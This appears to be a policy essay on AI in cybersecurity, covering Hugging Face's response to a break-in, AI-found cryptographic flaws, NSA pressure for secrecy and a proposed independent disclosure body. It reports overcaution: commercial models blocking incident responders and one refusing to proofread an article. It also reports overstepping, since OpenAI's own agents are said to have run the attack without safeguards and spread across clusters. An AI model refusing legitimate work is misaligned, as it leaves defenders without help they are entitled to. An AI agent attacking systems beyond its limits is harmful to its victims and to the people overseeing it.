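Cyber safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the July break-in with leading commercial models, which it has not named. To reconstruct the attack, the team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this was because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

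The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. An analysis that would usually have taken days then took hours. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before they need it.

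The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thinks this part of the story deserves more attention than the break-in. Fortune (2026) also found that it attracted more interest than news of the autonomous attack. OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents, running without cyber safeguards. Willison partly blames the US government's threats of export controls for the growing limits on commercial models, and reports that Claude Fable 5 refused even to proofread an article about the incident.

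The refusals had some justification, however. A criminal who wants help with a stolen exploit could paste the same text and claim to be investigating a break-in. A model that sees only the text can't easily tell a criminal from an investigator, so the provider needs another way to know who is asking. Defense Access tries to provide one, since it covers both responding to break-ins and analysing malware.

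It would work only for a company that had applied in advance, because the target for a decision is two days, and the agents at Hugging Face went from controlling part of one server to running several clusters in 13 hours. Even an approved user may have some requests refused, though Anthropic says it is trying to reduce these refusals. Hugging Face's advice to keep a local model ready is therefore sound, whatever commercial providers offer.

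The case also complicates plans to protect US security by keeping American and Chinese AI apart. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that treating the two countries' AI as a zero-sum contest could harm US security, since a US company relied on a Chinese model in an emergency. But criminals can use GLM-5.2 too. One successful investigation shows that open models have defensive value, but not whether that value exceeds the harm they do.

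### Weaknesses that nobody would name

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had independently discovered mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. These flaws are harder to repair than a software flaw. Both companies found them while testing unreleased models, told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery.

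Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the December findings concern algorithms that are in use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

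The usual rules of coordinated disclosure fit this case badly. The photo library has one maintainer, who can add a line of code, but a cryptographic algorithm may be in thousands of products from different makers, all of whom have to replace it. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the replacements, the post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to these standards to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A 90-day disclosure deadline would expire long before most of the internet was ready.

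Secrecy also had drawbacks. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move immediately, but on the same day it and other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even security experts struggling to judge the danger while the price of bitcoin plunged.

Some companies knew more than others. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying his firm had received a briefing but couldn't yet share all the details. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the main older methods for exchanging keys and signing data, needed replacing. A company without a briefing could follow that advice but couldn't tell which systems to replace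 first.

Withholding the methods seems clearly right when a repair takes years. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is less clear. Publishing them would help defenders set priorities and let independent cryptographers look for the same weaknesses, but it would also show attackers where to direct their computing power. A delay in naming the algorithms is reasonable, since the main advice would be to adopt the post-quantum standards either way. An indefinite delay would be less reasonable, and the companies have not published an end date.

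### When a government wants the secret

The companies' dealings with the NSA had begun months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

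All three companies paused, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

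Giving the NSA a first look is worrying because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting secrets. An agency that learns of a weakness before everybody else can use it for spying, and then has a reason to delay the repair. So far, though, the NSA has publicly told people to replace vulnerable systems quickly, and VandeHei says its warning came sooner than the companies expected. That is some evidence of good faith, but replacing systems is slow, and an agency could urge people to do it while still using the weakness in the meantime, and outsiders would have no way to know.

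OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to control who sees such findings and when, because the government has an unusually strong interest in encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects restrictions to fail because foreign companies would continue the research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese companies are working on the same problems, the pause may have used up most of the American lead in this area.

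Pausing also interferes with testing the replacements. The joint statement argues that people come to trust a cryptographic system after repeated attempts to break it fail. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green called the current change of standards an ideal time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because people could still choose between new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). In late November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, but it would be better to learn of a practical one before the whole internet has moved to those standards.

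A short pause to secure the findings and warn the most exposed users is therefore easy to defend, but an open-ended one isn't. The same is true of secrecy about the government's role. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and he approves of the officials' caution. The officials may have been right each time, but outsiders can't check whether they acted to protect the public or to keep a vulnerability for their own use.

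### An independent body

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent organisation that brings together companies and public bodies might eventually be best placed to run such work. It did not say what powers the organisation would have, who would pay for it or which governments would take part. For now, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access to its verification programme at its sole discretion.

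An independent body could take over the decisions in which a developer's interests conflict most with other people's. It could decide who qualifies for access, set the order in which outside experts check flaws, and agree on when to publish. An overwhelmed maintainer could ask it for more time instead of negotiating with a company that wants to announce its results. The body could also publish how many flaws each developer was holding and for how long.

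Moving the work to a new organisation wouldn't create more skilled reviewers, and the organisation would have to compete for the same few people. The developers should therefore fund it in cash, not in credits for using their models. Anthropic already supports two joint repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle, and building on groups like these might be quicker than starting a new one.

The body also shouldn't store the details of everyone's unfixed flaws in one place. Maintainers and developers could keep those details and give it only dates, severity ratings and hashes, which would let it prove later that somebody had delayed acting on a report. It would need members from several countries and a rule against giving any intelligence agency early access without telling the affected maintainers. The US government has shown that it wants control over cryptography and may not accept such a rule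 there, so it is more realistic to begin with ordinary software flaws.

The body could usefully verify security teams in advance on behalf of every participating developer, and nobody would need to share a flaw. A company in Hugging Face's position could then get help from whichever model it chose within minutes of discovering a break-in, without having to prove to each provider that it was the victim.
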